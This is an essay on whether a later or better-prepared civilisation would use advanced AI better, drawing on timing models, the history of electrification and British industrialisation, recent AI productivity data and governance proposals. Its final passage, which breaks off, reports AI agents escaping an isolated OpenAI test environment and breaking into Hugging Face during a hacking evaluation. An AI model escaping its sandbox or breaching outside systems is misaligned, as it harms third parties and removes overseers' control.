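# Would a Future Civilisation Make Better Use of Advanced AI Than Ours?

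## What would count as making better use of advanced AI?

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Philosophers, and later economists, have argued for more than two decades about when it would be best for such powerful technology to arrive. Part of the debate is about who would receive it. A later civilisation might know more and govern itself better, and so benefit more from advanced AI, or suffer less harm from it, than ours would. But it might also be worse placed to use the technology well, or might never exist.

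Much of the argument is about superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition in 1997, quoted in LessWrong's *Superintelligence* entry: an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. The AI transition is the period in which people first build advanced AI and it takes on a large share of the world's work and decisions.

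Suppose two societies receive the same AI system, with the same hidden faults. In one, independent laboratories test it for a year before anyone connects it to anything important, courts can stop officials from misusing it, and ministers have some practice in weighing a machine's advice. In the other, a faction of the security service holds the only copy. The system could design the same vaccines in both societies, but the faction might never ask for them, or might use the same abilities to find its opponents. Nobody there is checking the system for dangerous faults either.

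The example is invented, but its point is a common one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that some actors would use superintelligence for widely shared ends, some for their own narrow interests and some for a harmful ideology. MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a more mundane case. In March 2025, a British or American civil servant working in a sensitive area could not easily use the most powerful models available to the general public.

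The two societies differ in readiness, meaning how well a society's knowledge, institutions and values equip it to use advanced AI safely and for good ends. Coming later in time is at best a rough sign of readiness.

### Three later civilisations

"A future civilisation" can mean our own society some decades from now, if advanced AI arrives late because it proved hard to build. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and William MacAskill compare scenarios in which AI takes over all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2035 scenario, governments and firms have had about a decade to get used to AI at the current level or better. In the 2045 scenario, China is about as likely as the United States to lead in AI.

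If advanced AI doesn't arrive until 2045, the likely reason is that each improvement was difficult, expensive or slow. Taylor and MacAskill expect the same difficulty to slow the final stage of progress to superintelligence. Institutions would then get more warning, and more help from AI systems of roughly human ability along the way. So part of the apparent advantage of a later society comes from slower AI progress rather than from the society itself.

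A deliberate slowdown offers no such guarantee. If a society already knows how to build advanced AI and is holding back, it could complete the last stage quickly once it resumes. The length of the slowdown matters too, since a few months of testing and a century of preparation would produce very different societies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), call for a global ban on advanced AI under a treaty of unlimited duration. Yet Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, observes that they seem to want superintelligence built eventually, presumably after a very long delay and with a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the planet through safely. On that reading, the best-known advocates of a ban are betting that a future civilisation could do what ours cannot. In many of Bostrom's own scenarios, the best course is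 to reach the capability fast and then pause briefly before full deployment.

"Future civilisation" can also mean one rebuilt after a catastrophic setback, a disaster short of extinction that sets technology back by at least a century. Forethought's note discusses this case only briefly and pessimistically. Taylor and MacAskill suggest that a catastrophe that killed billions could leave the survivors less democratic, less cooperative and less open-minded about morality. They also allow for "rerun risk", the danger from having to go through the whole hazardous period again.

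These three cases need separate evidence. Someone could think, without contradiction, that our grandchildren would handle advanced AI better than we would and that the survivors of a nuclear war would handle it worse.

### Survival, the transition and what comes after

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. A civilisation that waits faces two kinds of existential risk. State risk builds up with the time spent in some condition, such as living with nuclear weapons. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody tries to deflect it. Step risk comes with making a particular change, such as first deploying superintelligence, however long the civilisation has waited.

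The size of a step risk does not generally depend on how long the step takes, so there is no presumption for or against postponing it. Delaying the deployment of superintelligence by twenty years makes it safer only if people do something in those years that makes it safer.

Putting the pieces together, the expected value of an AI transition at date T is

S(T) × (1 − P(T)) × F(T)

Here S is the chance that civilisation survives until T, and P is the chance that the transition then ends in existential catastrophe. F is the value of the future if the transition avoids catastrophe, on a scale where 0 is no future and 1 is about the best future within reach. State risk on the way to T lowers S, and step risk raises P. The last two factors follow Taylor and MacAskill, who picture the value of the future as the area of a rectangle whose sides are the chance of avoiding an AI takeover and the value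 of the future without one.

The figures below are invented, and serve only to show how the sum behaves.

| Case | S | 1 − P | F | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition now | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| In twenty years, low danger meanwhile | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| In twenty years, high danger meanwhile | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.32 (rounded) |

In the middle row, the later society is better prepared on both counts and loses very little by waiting, so it comes out well ahead. In the bottom row it is just as well prepared, but a 30% chance that civilisation doesn't survive that long cancels the advantage. The break-even point is a survival chance of about 71%, which over twenty years means a risk of roughly 1.7% a year, compared with about 0.1% in the middle row. With these numbers, someone who puts the annual risk to civilisation at 0.1% should want to wait, while someone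 who puts it at about 2% should not, even if they agree about everything else.

Readiness acts on both P and F. Understanding how to control AI systems lowers P by making a society less likely to lose control of one. Courts and elections that can withstand a grab for power protect F. Some assets, such as officials who have time to react, help with both. In the table, raising F from 0.40 to 0.50 multiplies the result by 1.25, while cutting P from 20% to 10% multiplies it by 1.125. Perfect safety would multiply the first row's result by at most 1.25, while a perfect future would multiply it by 2.5. These comparisons depend entirely on the starting values of P and F. Yudkowsky and Soares regard catastrophe as almost certain, and for anyone who agrees with them, nearly all the room for improvement lies in P. MacAskill argues in *We're Not Ready for AGI (with Will MacAskill)*, a Future of Life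 Institute podcast interview, that improving the quality of the future deserves as much priority as preventing catastrophe.

Some people would leave F out of the calculation. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, many who expect superintelligence think the outcome depends entirely on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. They expect misaligned AI to disempower humanity permanently and aligned AI to solve our other problems. On this view, F would be close to 1 for any society that solved alignment, and making "better use" of AI would just mean building it more safely.

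*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is largely an argument against this view, and its argument from timing seems the hardest to answer. A group of people could use moderately capable AI to seize a country or a company before any superintelligence existed to help prevent it, and they would then control the superintelligence as well. Other remedies work only in advance. Two rivals who don't know which of them will win might agree to share power, because both prefer a guaranteed fifth of it to a one-in-five chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to agree. If this is right, a society can solve the technical problem completely and still end up with a poor future.

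We can only guess how poor. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated something like F for their three dates by multiplying the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, of avoiding other catastrophes, of enough people with good enough values holding power, and of those people reasoning and bargaining their way to a good result. Taylor's estimates were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. MacAskill's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Both estimates were highest for 2035, but Taylor's were three to five times MacAskill's, and they warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have favoured 2027.

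In a calculation like the one above, multiplying their answers by S would count some disasters twice, because the "other catastrophes" in their list include wars and pandemics before the transition. A worldwide dictatorship armed with AI could also be counted twice. If it permanently wasted most of humanity's future, it would be an existential catastrophe and belong under P, but Taylor and MacAskill reserve P for takeover by AI and count the dictatorship against F. Where the outcome is worth close to nothing, either choice gives about the same product, as long as the dictatorship is counted only once.

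### Whose good counts

On the impersonal view, the lives of all possible future people count, including those whose existence depends on our choice. On the person-affecting view, choices matter for their effects on people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. The sum above fits the impersonal view far more naturally, because S measures whether civilisation survives, rather than whether any particular person in it does.

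Bostrom puts the number of deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day. At that rate, roughly 1.2 billion people would die during the twenty years of waiting in the invented example, even in the row where civilisation survives with 98% probability. If advanced AI could have prevented many of those deaths, they count against delay. On the impersonal view, this loss is real but small compared with the value of all the generations that might follow. Someone who takes the person-affecting view would replace S with the chance that people now alive live to see T, and F with what those people stand to gain. On that view, even if a civilisation two centuries from now could make superb use of advanced AI, that would be no reason for us to wait.

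The difference also matters for who decides. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept a higher risk.

### From 2003 to 2026

The debate began with the losses caused by delay. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) observes that the energy of stars goes unused while humanity remains on Earth. It concludes that those who count all future lives should still put safety ahead of speed, while those who count only existing people must weigh safety against speed. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) turned to the danger from AI itself. The EA Forum's entry credits it with the distinction between state and step risk, though some mentions of the distinction predate the book.

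Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) placed the question in a longer history. Ord, also a philosopher, argues that since the first atomic test in 1945 humanity has had the power to destroy itself but not the wisdom to be trusted with it. He expects this to last a few centuries at most, because people will either learn restraint or succumb. Other writers use "the time of perils" for such a period, in which humanity can destroy itself but cannot yet protect itself. Ord's account gives a reason to delay dangerous steps while humanity lacks wisdom, but also a reason not to delay too long, because the risk accumulates. Over the next few years, several authors modelled this trade-off mathematically, and their work included a rule for when to stop waiting.

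In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, regretted that AI's opportunities, and no longer its risks, were driving many political decisions. Bostrom's paper on timing, published the same year, compares developing superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. It rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström grouped the paper with one by Amodei as arguments for accelerating AI, a position he called "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

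Bostrom claimed less than that. In his opening note to the online version, he explains that he set aside the impersonal analysis and that other factors would affect which timeline is best overall. A reply in the paper's LessWrong discussion, apparently by him, adds that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whose good counts, and that part would remain even if everyone agreed on the odds.

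In a note published in January 2026, Taylor and MacAskill returned to the quality of the society that receives the technology. They at first expected worlds where advanced AI arrives later to be more valuable, provided AI did not take over, because those where it arrives early looked so chaotic. After working through the estimates, and in particular allowing for the greater influence of authoritarian governments on longer timelines, they no longer thought this was obvious.

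## Do the benefits of a powerful technology depend on the society that receives it?

Economists call a technology general-purpose when people can keep improving it and use it in most parts of the economy, as they did with steam engines, electricity and computers. Buying such a technology is often easier than making the other changes needed to benefit from it. An American factory owner who bought electric motors in 1910 might also have needed a new building, workers with other skills, and a power company with legal permission to run lines from the next county. Whether the workers received any of the extra profit depended partly on how easily the owner could replace them.

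If most of the benefit comes from these surrounding changes, a better-prepared civilisation could get far more out of the same AI than ours would. Who receives the AI matters much less if most of the benefit comes from the technology itself.

The surrounding changes take time and cost money, and they are hard to see in economic statistics. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) summarises their argument that a general-purpose technology can require large, initially unmeasured investments in organisation and other intangible assets before any measured gains appear. For example, a firm has 100 people who each make one unit a day, and it takes ten of them off production to redesign the work around a new machine. Output drops to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%,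 although the ten are producing something valuable. Once they return to production, everyone makes 1.3 units a day, and productivity seems to jump. On a graph, the line dips and then climbs, like a J. During the dip, a firm that is investing sensibly looks much the same in the statistics as one that is wasting its money.

### Electricity in American factories

Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet around 1900, only 3% of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories. These figures come from *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, as cited in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. David used electricity's slow start to explain why a wave of inventions in electronics and biotechnology had brought disappointingly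 slow productivity gains in his own time.

Factory layout was a large part of the reason. According to History News Network's account of David's argument, a steam-powered factory ran from one huge engine. Its owner stacked the floors around the engine, and belts all running at the same speed carried power to the machines. Many owners who adopted electricity used motors to turn sections of the old shafting, each driving a group of machines, and left the rest of the factory unchanged.

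The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could arrange machines in the order in which materials passed through them, and could alter one department without shutting down the others. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) found that electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades before that, but grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, so a few lucky inventions can't explain it.

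Part of the delay was economic, because the old factories still worked and it didn't pay to scrap them. But David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, when large regional power companies had largely escaped regulation by individual towns and could attract investors. The labour market also changed. Before the First World War, more than a million Europeans a year had been arriving in the United States. The war stopped them coming, and Congress then kept most of them out. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to general prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer. This suited the new factories, which were more vulnerable to disruption and gave individual workers more discretion.

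America got far more out of electric motors in 1925 than in 1900, but it is less clear that the country had become wiser. Some of the changes behind this gain were deliberate improvements in engineering and management, but others followed from a war and immigration laws that had nothing to do with electricity. A later society can be better placed to use a technology because of changes that nobody planned and many people would not have chosen.

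### Who gained from British industrialisation

Productivity figures also don't show who receives the gains. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) estimated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. On these figures, two generations of workers received little of what the industrial revolution produced. Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

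In Allen's explanation, the accumulation of capital mattered much more than reform. New machines made capital more valuable, so profits rose, and capital's share of national income grew from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to over 40% by the middle of the nineteenth. The owners saved and invested much of their profits. By about 1850 there was enough capital to match the new technology, and from then on wages rose along with productivity. Allen's model of the economy, in which savings come out of profits and rents, reproduced both periods fairly well. He suggests that other features of the time, such as the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846, may have been incidental.

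In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue instead that ordinary people shared in the gains from industry only once they had enough power to insist on it, through trade unions, the vote and the reforms these made possible. Their wider claim, in Ruan's summary, is that societies choose the direction of innovation through their institutions, and can develop technologies that automate work and monitor workers or ones that complement human abilities.

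The dates fit this account only loosely. Wages in Allen's series were already growing in the middle decades of the century, but Parliament didn't give many urban working men the vote until 1867, or unions a secure legal footing until 1871. Parliament had begun to restrict factory work earlier, though, and political pressure may help explain why wages kept up with output for so long afterwards. Allen's model fits the data without including unions, but that doesn't prove unions made no difference.

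The gap between output and wages may also have been smaller than Allen estimated. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, compared the two again using newer estimates of national income. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by about 16% and workers' real earnings by about 12%. The gap then widened for a while, but by 1850 it was small again. Crafts also found that labour's share of national income rose from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen estimated that it fell to 44%. Labour's share could rise while real earnings lagged behind output because the prices of British manufactures such as cotton cloth were falling quickly, so wages could keep pace with the value of what the economy produced and still buy a working family only slightly more.

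If Crafts is right, British workers kept their share of income through decades in which they had very little political power, and the period is weak evidence for Acemoglu and Johnson's thesis, though their argument does not rest on Britain alone. The size of Engels' pause is disputed, which matters when it is cited as a warning about AI, and Crafts thinks slow productivity growth was the bigger problem. By his estimates, steam power made little difference until after 1830, more than sixty years after James Watt patented his engine.

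### What firms have got out of AI so far

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect AI to follow the same course. They separate inventing new AI methods, such as large language models, from developing products that use them, and both of these from the adoption of those products by people and firms. Each stage has its own speed and limits. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades because these depend on the slower stages. They think institutions have a great deal of influence over the outcome. They describe the essay as a statement of their worldview and don't claim to have proved it.

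Software is a hard test for that worldview, because programmers adopted AI sooner than almost anyone and can start using a new tool the same day. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, between 2022 and 2026. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, and covered three generations of tools. The first completed lines of code as the developer typed, the next wrote and edited code alongside the developer, and the latest could finish a task alone.

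Developers who used all three made 180% more commits (bundles of related changes to a program), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. Four large app marketplaces gained new apps at varying rates, but total use of newly launched apps didn't rise in any of them. Many of the extra apps had almost no users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether this is because the apps were poor or people hadn't discovered them yet. Their data also leave out most of the software that companies write for internal use.

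They attribute the shrinking gains to the steps that people still carry out, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Their estimate of how poorly AI's output substitutes for that human effort, an elasticity of 0.25, has a striking consequence. A simplified version of their model, for a single step, is

Y = [½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³]^(−1/3)

where X is the work arriving from AI, H is the human effort at that step and Y is what comes out. The exponents follow from the elasticity, while the equal weights are invented for the example. If X and H both start at 1, Y is 1. Doubling X raises Y to about 1.21. Raising X without limit only gets Y to 1.26. As long as the human step stays the same, a vastly better machine makes almost no further difference.

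Other firms report something similar. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June for the consultancy McKinsey. Eighty per cent of respondents who used AI at work said it had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added to their organisation's operating profit. The second figure had hardly changed in a year, although more organisations were using AI on a large scale. BABL AI reported a separate survey of executives in which over 80% of firms had seen no effect on employment or productivity in three years.

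The J-curve predicts a period like this, but so does the hypothesis that AI isn't very useful to most firms, and a survey can't yet distinguish between these explanations. About 6% of McKinsey's respondents came from "high performers", organisations that attributed at least 5% of their operating profit to AI. These organisations were more likely than others to have redesigned their work around it. David's history would lead us to expect this, but McKinsey sells advice on redesigning work, and firms that were already well run may be more likely both to redesign their work and to prosper.

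The gains are uneven between people as well. Studies of set tasks have mostly found that AI helps beginners more. According to Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2026), in *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies*, junior software developers became 21% to 67% more productive in such studies, and senior ones 7% to 26%. But AI may widen the gap between beginners and experienced workers when they choose their own projects. Simone Daniotti and colleagues (2025), in *Global diffusion and impact of generative AI*, trained a classifier to spot AI-written code in the work of 170,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that experienced programmers received nearly all the gains.

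### Differences between countries

The International Monetary Fund scores countries on their preparedness for AI, based on digital infrastructure, skills, openness to innovation, and regulation and ethics. Gambacorta and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements simulated what would happen if AI raised productivity by about half a percentage point a year for a decade. The output gap between rich countries and emerging economies would widen by more than 2 percentage points. If the less prepared countries closed half of their preparedness gap with the United States, the output gap would widen by less than 1 point. The simulation assumes that preparedness matters, so it can only show how large the effect would be if that were true.

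Direct evidence is more limited. The Milken Institute found a correlation of 0.85 between the quality of institutions and business use of AI in about 18 countries. About a fifth of firms in Belgium, Ireland and the United Kingdom had gone beyond basic uses, against about a tenth in Greece and Poland. But these figures measure use, not benefit, and countries with good institutions tend to be rich, which would help their firms adopt AI anyway.

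Information technology offers a better comparison, because similar firms could buy it at similar prices. Silicon Continent's *What explains heterogeneity in AI adoption?* cites a 2012 study by Nick Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen, which found that American firms invested more in IT than others did and earned higher returns. Differences in management practices explained most of their advantage.

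A society can also benefit from what others do with a technology. In *AI meets trade*, a paper for the OECD, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) modelled how AI affects trade. In their model, countries that were slow to adopt AI still gained from cheaper imports, though they needed to adopt it themselves to stay competitive in the industries it affected most. Similarly, a badly governed country could import a vaccine that AI had helped to design, even if it couldn't have invented the vaccine itself, provided that somebody sold it and the government let it in.

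### Could AI do the organising itself?

All this evidence concerns technologies that could not reorganise a factory, run a ministry or train their own users. Advanced AI, by definition, could do nearly all the intellectual part of that work. One objection, then, is that it would make the complementary changes itself, so even a poorly prepared society would soon enjoy most of the benefits.

Amodei partly supports this view in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on what AI could achieve if things go well. He imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working at ten to a hundred times human speed, and asks what would limit them. He frames the question in terms of the "marginal returns to intelligence". Another pilot adds little to an air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes, and a society with plenty of intelligence will similarly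 be limited by something else. Experiments take time because cells and animals grow at their own pace. Data may not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and the laws of physics can't be changed. He adds that laws, habits and governments hold back many things that would work technically, such as nuclear power and supersonic flight.

He expects these limits to be strict at first and then to loosen. AI systems might develop laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments, or help improve how clinical trials are run. He thinks the most important discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as fast, partly because scientists have often overlooked possibilities already open to them. They had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence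 in Research and Development*, formally models the same idea. In the model, the gain in any field depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are.

Critics have questioned Amodei's forecast as both too fast and too slow. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) expects slower progress than he does because it sees human imperfections and existing institutions as more binding constraints. In LessWrong's discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reader asks how anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided.

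The reader has a point wherever the bottleneck is a shortage of skilled work. In the simplified model of a software release, the ceiling is 1.26 only because H stays at 1. If AI could take over reviewing and testing, and multiply the effective effort at that step by ten, the ceiling would rise to 12.6. Demirer says in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that AI tools can already relieve steps that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. A system that had such knowledge could relieve the others too. It could also run a new firm from the start, with no old routines to undo. Advanced AI would therefore probably need less time for the kind of adjustment that took decades with electricity, perhaps much less.

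But an expert adviser could not have solved all of electricity's problems either. If a brilliant engineer had drawn up plans for the single-storey electric factory in 1890, the owner would still have had a working steam-powered one, and the town council would still have had a say over the power lines. Some obstacles exist because people disagree or because they profit from the status quo. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* gives American healthcare and defence procurement as examples. People have had ideas for improving both for decades, but the political will has been missing.

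AI might help with these cases too, for instance by finding a compromise that nobody had thought of. Or it might give one side the means to win outright, which would remove the bottleneck but make the result depend heavily on which side had the AI and what that side wanted. Amodei proposes in his essay that a coalition of democracies use powerful AI to gain a decisive advantage over its adversaries, but he also assumes that a well-behaved AI would not break laws or harm people to achieve its goals. Where AI respects such limits, people can still refuse beneficial changes, and a society that does so will go without the benefits, at least for some time.

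The objection is weakest on who gains. In the United States of the 1920s, wages rose when workers became scarce. In Allen's account of Britain, they rose once there was enough capital to employ everyone, and in Acemoglu and Johnson's account, unions got results by threatening to strike. All three explanations assume that owners need workers. If AI could do most of the work, including the organising, owners would need workers much less, and what people received would depend more on who owned the AI systems, on taxes and on the law. So even if advanced AI made total output less dependent on the society that receives it, the distribution of that output could depend more on that society.

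### Ready through use

These societies adapted to their technologies by using them rather than by waiting. American manufacturers learned how to lay out electric factories by building them, and the power companies grew because they had customers. British factory workers organised in towns that the factories had created. Firms are now learning which steps hold AI back by using it and seeing where work piles up, and a whole society might learn in much the same way through gradual use. In the historical cases, the same technology did more for a later society than for an earlier one, but the later society had years of experience with it. These cases give no reason to think that if Americans had banned electric motors from 1890 to 1920, they would have used them any better after the ban than they could have in 1890.

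Those Americans could have copied another country, and latecomers often do well by avoiding other people's mistakes. A single country that holds back from AI might gain in the same way, but if the whole world held back, there would be no one to learn from.

The mistakes were also survivable. A manufacturer who put the machines in the wrong place lost money, and a competitor did better the next year. Low wages in the 1830s did terrible harm to workers but did not stop their grandchildren from earning more. Many who want to delay superintelligence believe that the first serious mistake with it could be impossible to recover from. If they are right, a society can't rely on trial and error, which is how Britain and America learned to use steam and electricity. It would have to learn from weaker systems, or from preparation that doesn't involve using the technology at all, and these cases contain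 no example of such preparation.

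## What would a society need in order to use advanced AI well?

Factory owners learned to use electric motors partly by making mistakes. A society that can't safely learn about superintelligence that way needs some idea beforehand of what to prepare. The most detailed proposal lists twelve goals, while a public statement with more than 130,000 signatures sets only two conditions.

### Twelve aims

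Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive this century, and ask what good policy would then look like. To avoid relying on a particular political philosophy, they ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change whatever priorities someone already has.

A socialist usually gives economic equality more weight than a libertarian does, and the special circumstances created by superintelligence could change how much weight each should give it. In the simplest case, both should increase the weight they give it today by the same amount, so the libertarian would still care less about equality than the socialist, but both would care more than before. Bostrom and colleagues call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point. Here, each arrow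 shows how a person's current view should shift. The approach works only if the arrows form some pattern, because if superintelligence had an unrelated implication for every ideology, each shift would have to be listed separately.

Bostrom and colleagues list twelve desirable features. Four concern efficiency, which here means not wasting what superintelligence makes possible. Society should progress towards safe superintelligence soon enough for people now alive to benefit. It should have safety techniques that work without excessive cost or delay, and developers should have reasons to use them. It should avoid turbulence, such as badly designed laws rushed through. The most drastic of the four is "conditional stabilization". Suppose AI helped someone discover a weapon that could destroy humanity and was cheap and easy to build. Preventing its use might take intensive global surveillance,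 the suppression of some scientific knowledge, or a single authority that could overrule every state. Bostrom and colleagues think a society might need to have such an option ready.

Three of these needs concern allocation, or who gets what. One is that everybody exposed to the risk should get some of the benefit. For example, a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would share the danger, so fairness requires that she also gain if things turn out well. Another is continuity, which means that the transition shouldn't concentrate wealth and power, or redistribute them at random, more than it has to.

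The third is "epsilon-magnanimity", meaning at least a little generosity (mathematicians use epsilon for a very small positive quantity). An income of $40,000 a year for each of 7.6 billion people would cost about $304 trillion, more than twice what the world produced in 2017. After six doublings of the world economy, it would cost roughly 5% of output. In a world that rich, whether the wealthy gave anything at all would matter far more than whether they gave away 1% or 10% of their income.

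Two more requirements concern population, because AI could add new kinds of beings to society. Society should prevent "mind crime", the mistreatment of digital minds that can feel, and it should have a policy on creating such minds. A citizen who existed as software might make a million copies of herself before an election. A democracy would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict copying, or let political power go to whoever could pay for the most copies.

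The last three concern how decisions are made. Whoever governs the transition needs wisdom and technical understanding. They must be able to act fast, or slow AI down until they can keep up. They must also be able to adapt rules that have stopped working. For instance, many deals are now acceptable simply because both sides agreed to them. If an AI system could persuade almost anyone to accept almost anything, consent would offer little protection. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might then count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser.

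### Viatopia

MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) defines viatopia as an intermediate stage from which a society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. People can often recognise a good intermediate position without knowing the destination. A teenager with no career plans still gains from a good education, and lost hikers do well to climb to where they can see.

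MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, but many past utopias look appalling to later generations, and he expects ours would too. Protopians (a term he takes from the futurist Kevin Kelly) solve the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks this approach has much merit but would fail during the AI transition, when many huge problems would arrive together. For example, it offers no way to decide between speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain wisdom.

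MacAskill's list of what a viatopia needs starts from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, such as health and freedom of thought, which people have reason to want whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests equivalents for whole societies, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds that, to help it steer, a society should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and debate in ways that let better arguments win over time. It should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. Viatopia could take the form of a long reflection, a safe period in which humanity works out what to aim for.

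MacAskill calls the list provisional, but people would have to rely mostly on it. Nobody can observe directly whether a society is on track for a near-best future without knowing what such a future is like, so in practice people could only check whether the society had the things on the list and hope that these lead where he expects.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The statement is one sentence long, and Hardin (2026) quotes it in full in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control, and "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included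 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The institute has since listed 134,015 signatures.

The first condition guards against someone building a system that nobody can control, and the second against a few people taking that risk on behalf of everyone else. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. Neither condition directly covers who would control superintelligence or receive the gains, although the public could withhold its support until it was satisfied on both points.

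Of the two, public support is easier to measure. In a poll that the Institute released with the Statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the existing, unregulated path. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reports a survey of 1,004 likely American voters in which 69% supported a conditional prohibition. The Institute campaigns for such a prohibition, and Americans can't consent on behalf of the rest of the world, but these figures are hard to read as strong support for going ahead. A scientific consensus would be harder to establish, since people would disagree about whose opinion counts. The developers' own researchers know the systems best but also have the most to gain from approval.

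### Seven conditions

These proposals overlap, and most of their requirements fall under seven conditions. The proposals seldom include ways to measure these conditions, so the signs in the last column are only illustrations.

| Condition | Failure it would prevent | Possible sign that a society meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable methods for making AI safe | AI systems escape control or pursue aims nobody intended | Independent experts predict how new systems will behave under pressure, and are rarely wrong |
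| Coordination between firms and states | Rivals race each other and neglect safety | Rivals accept costly delays and can check that the others do too |
| Widely spread power | A small group uses AI to take over | Nobody could take over without help from people who are free to refuse |
| Sound public knowledge and debate | Governments and voters act on false or missing information | Outsiders hear of serious faults quickly and can test developers' claims |
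| Wide sharing of gains | Most people bear the risk and get little in return | Binding agreements exist before anyone knows who will win |
| Room to revise decisions | An early mistake becomes permanent | Major rules lapse unless people renew them |
| A policy on AI systems' interests | People mistreat vast numbers of AI systems that can suffer, or give AI systems political power by mistake | Someone has a duty to investigate, and the law sets out what follows |

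The events of 2026 are much more informative about the first and fourth rows than about the others.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two AI models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of how well they could hack. The models were running as agents, which means they could plan and carry out long series of actions by themselves. They had first got out of a test environment that OpenAI had intended to isolate.

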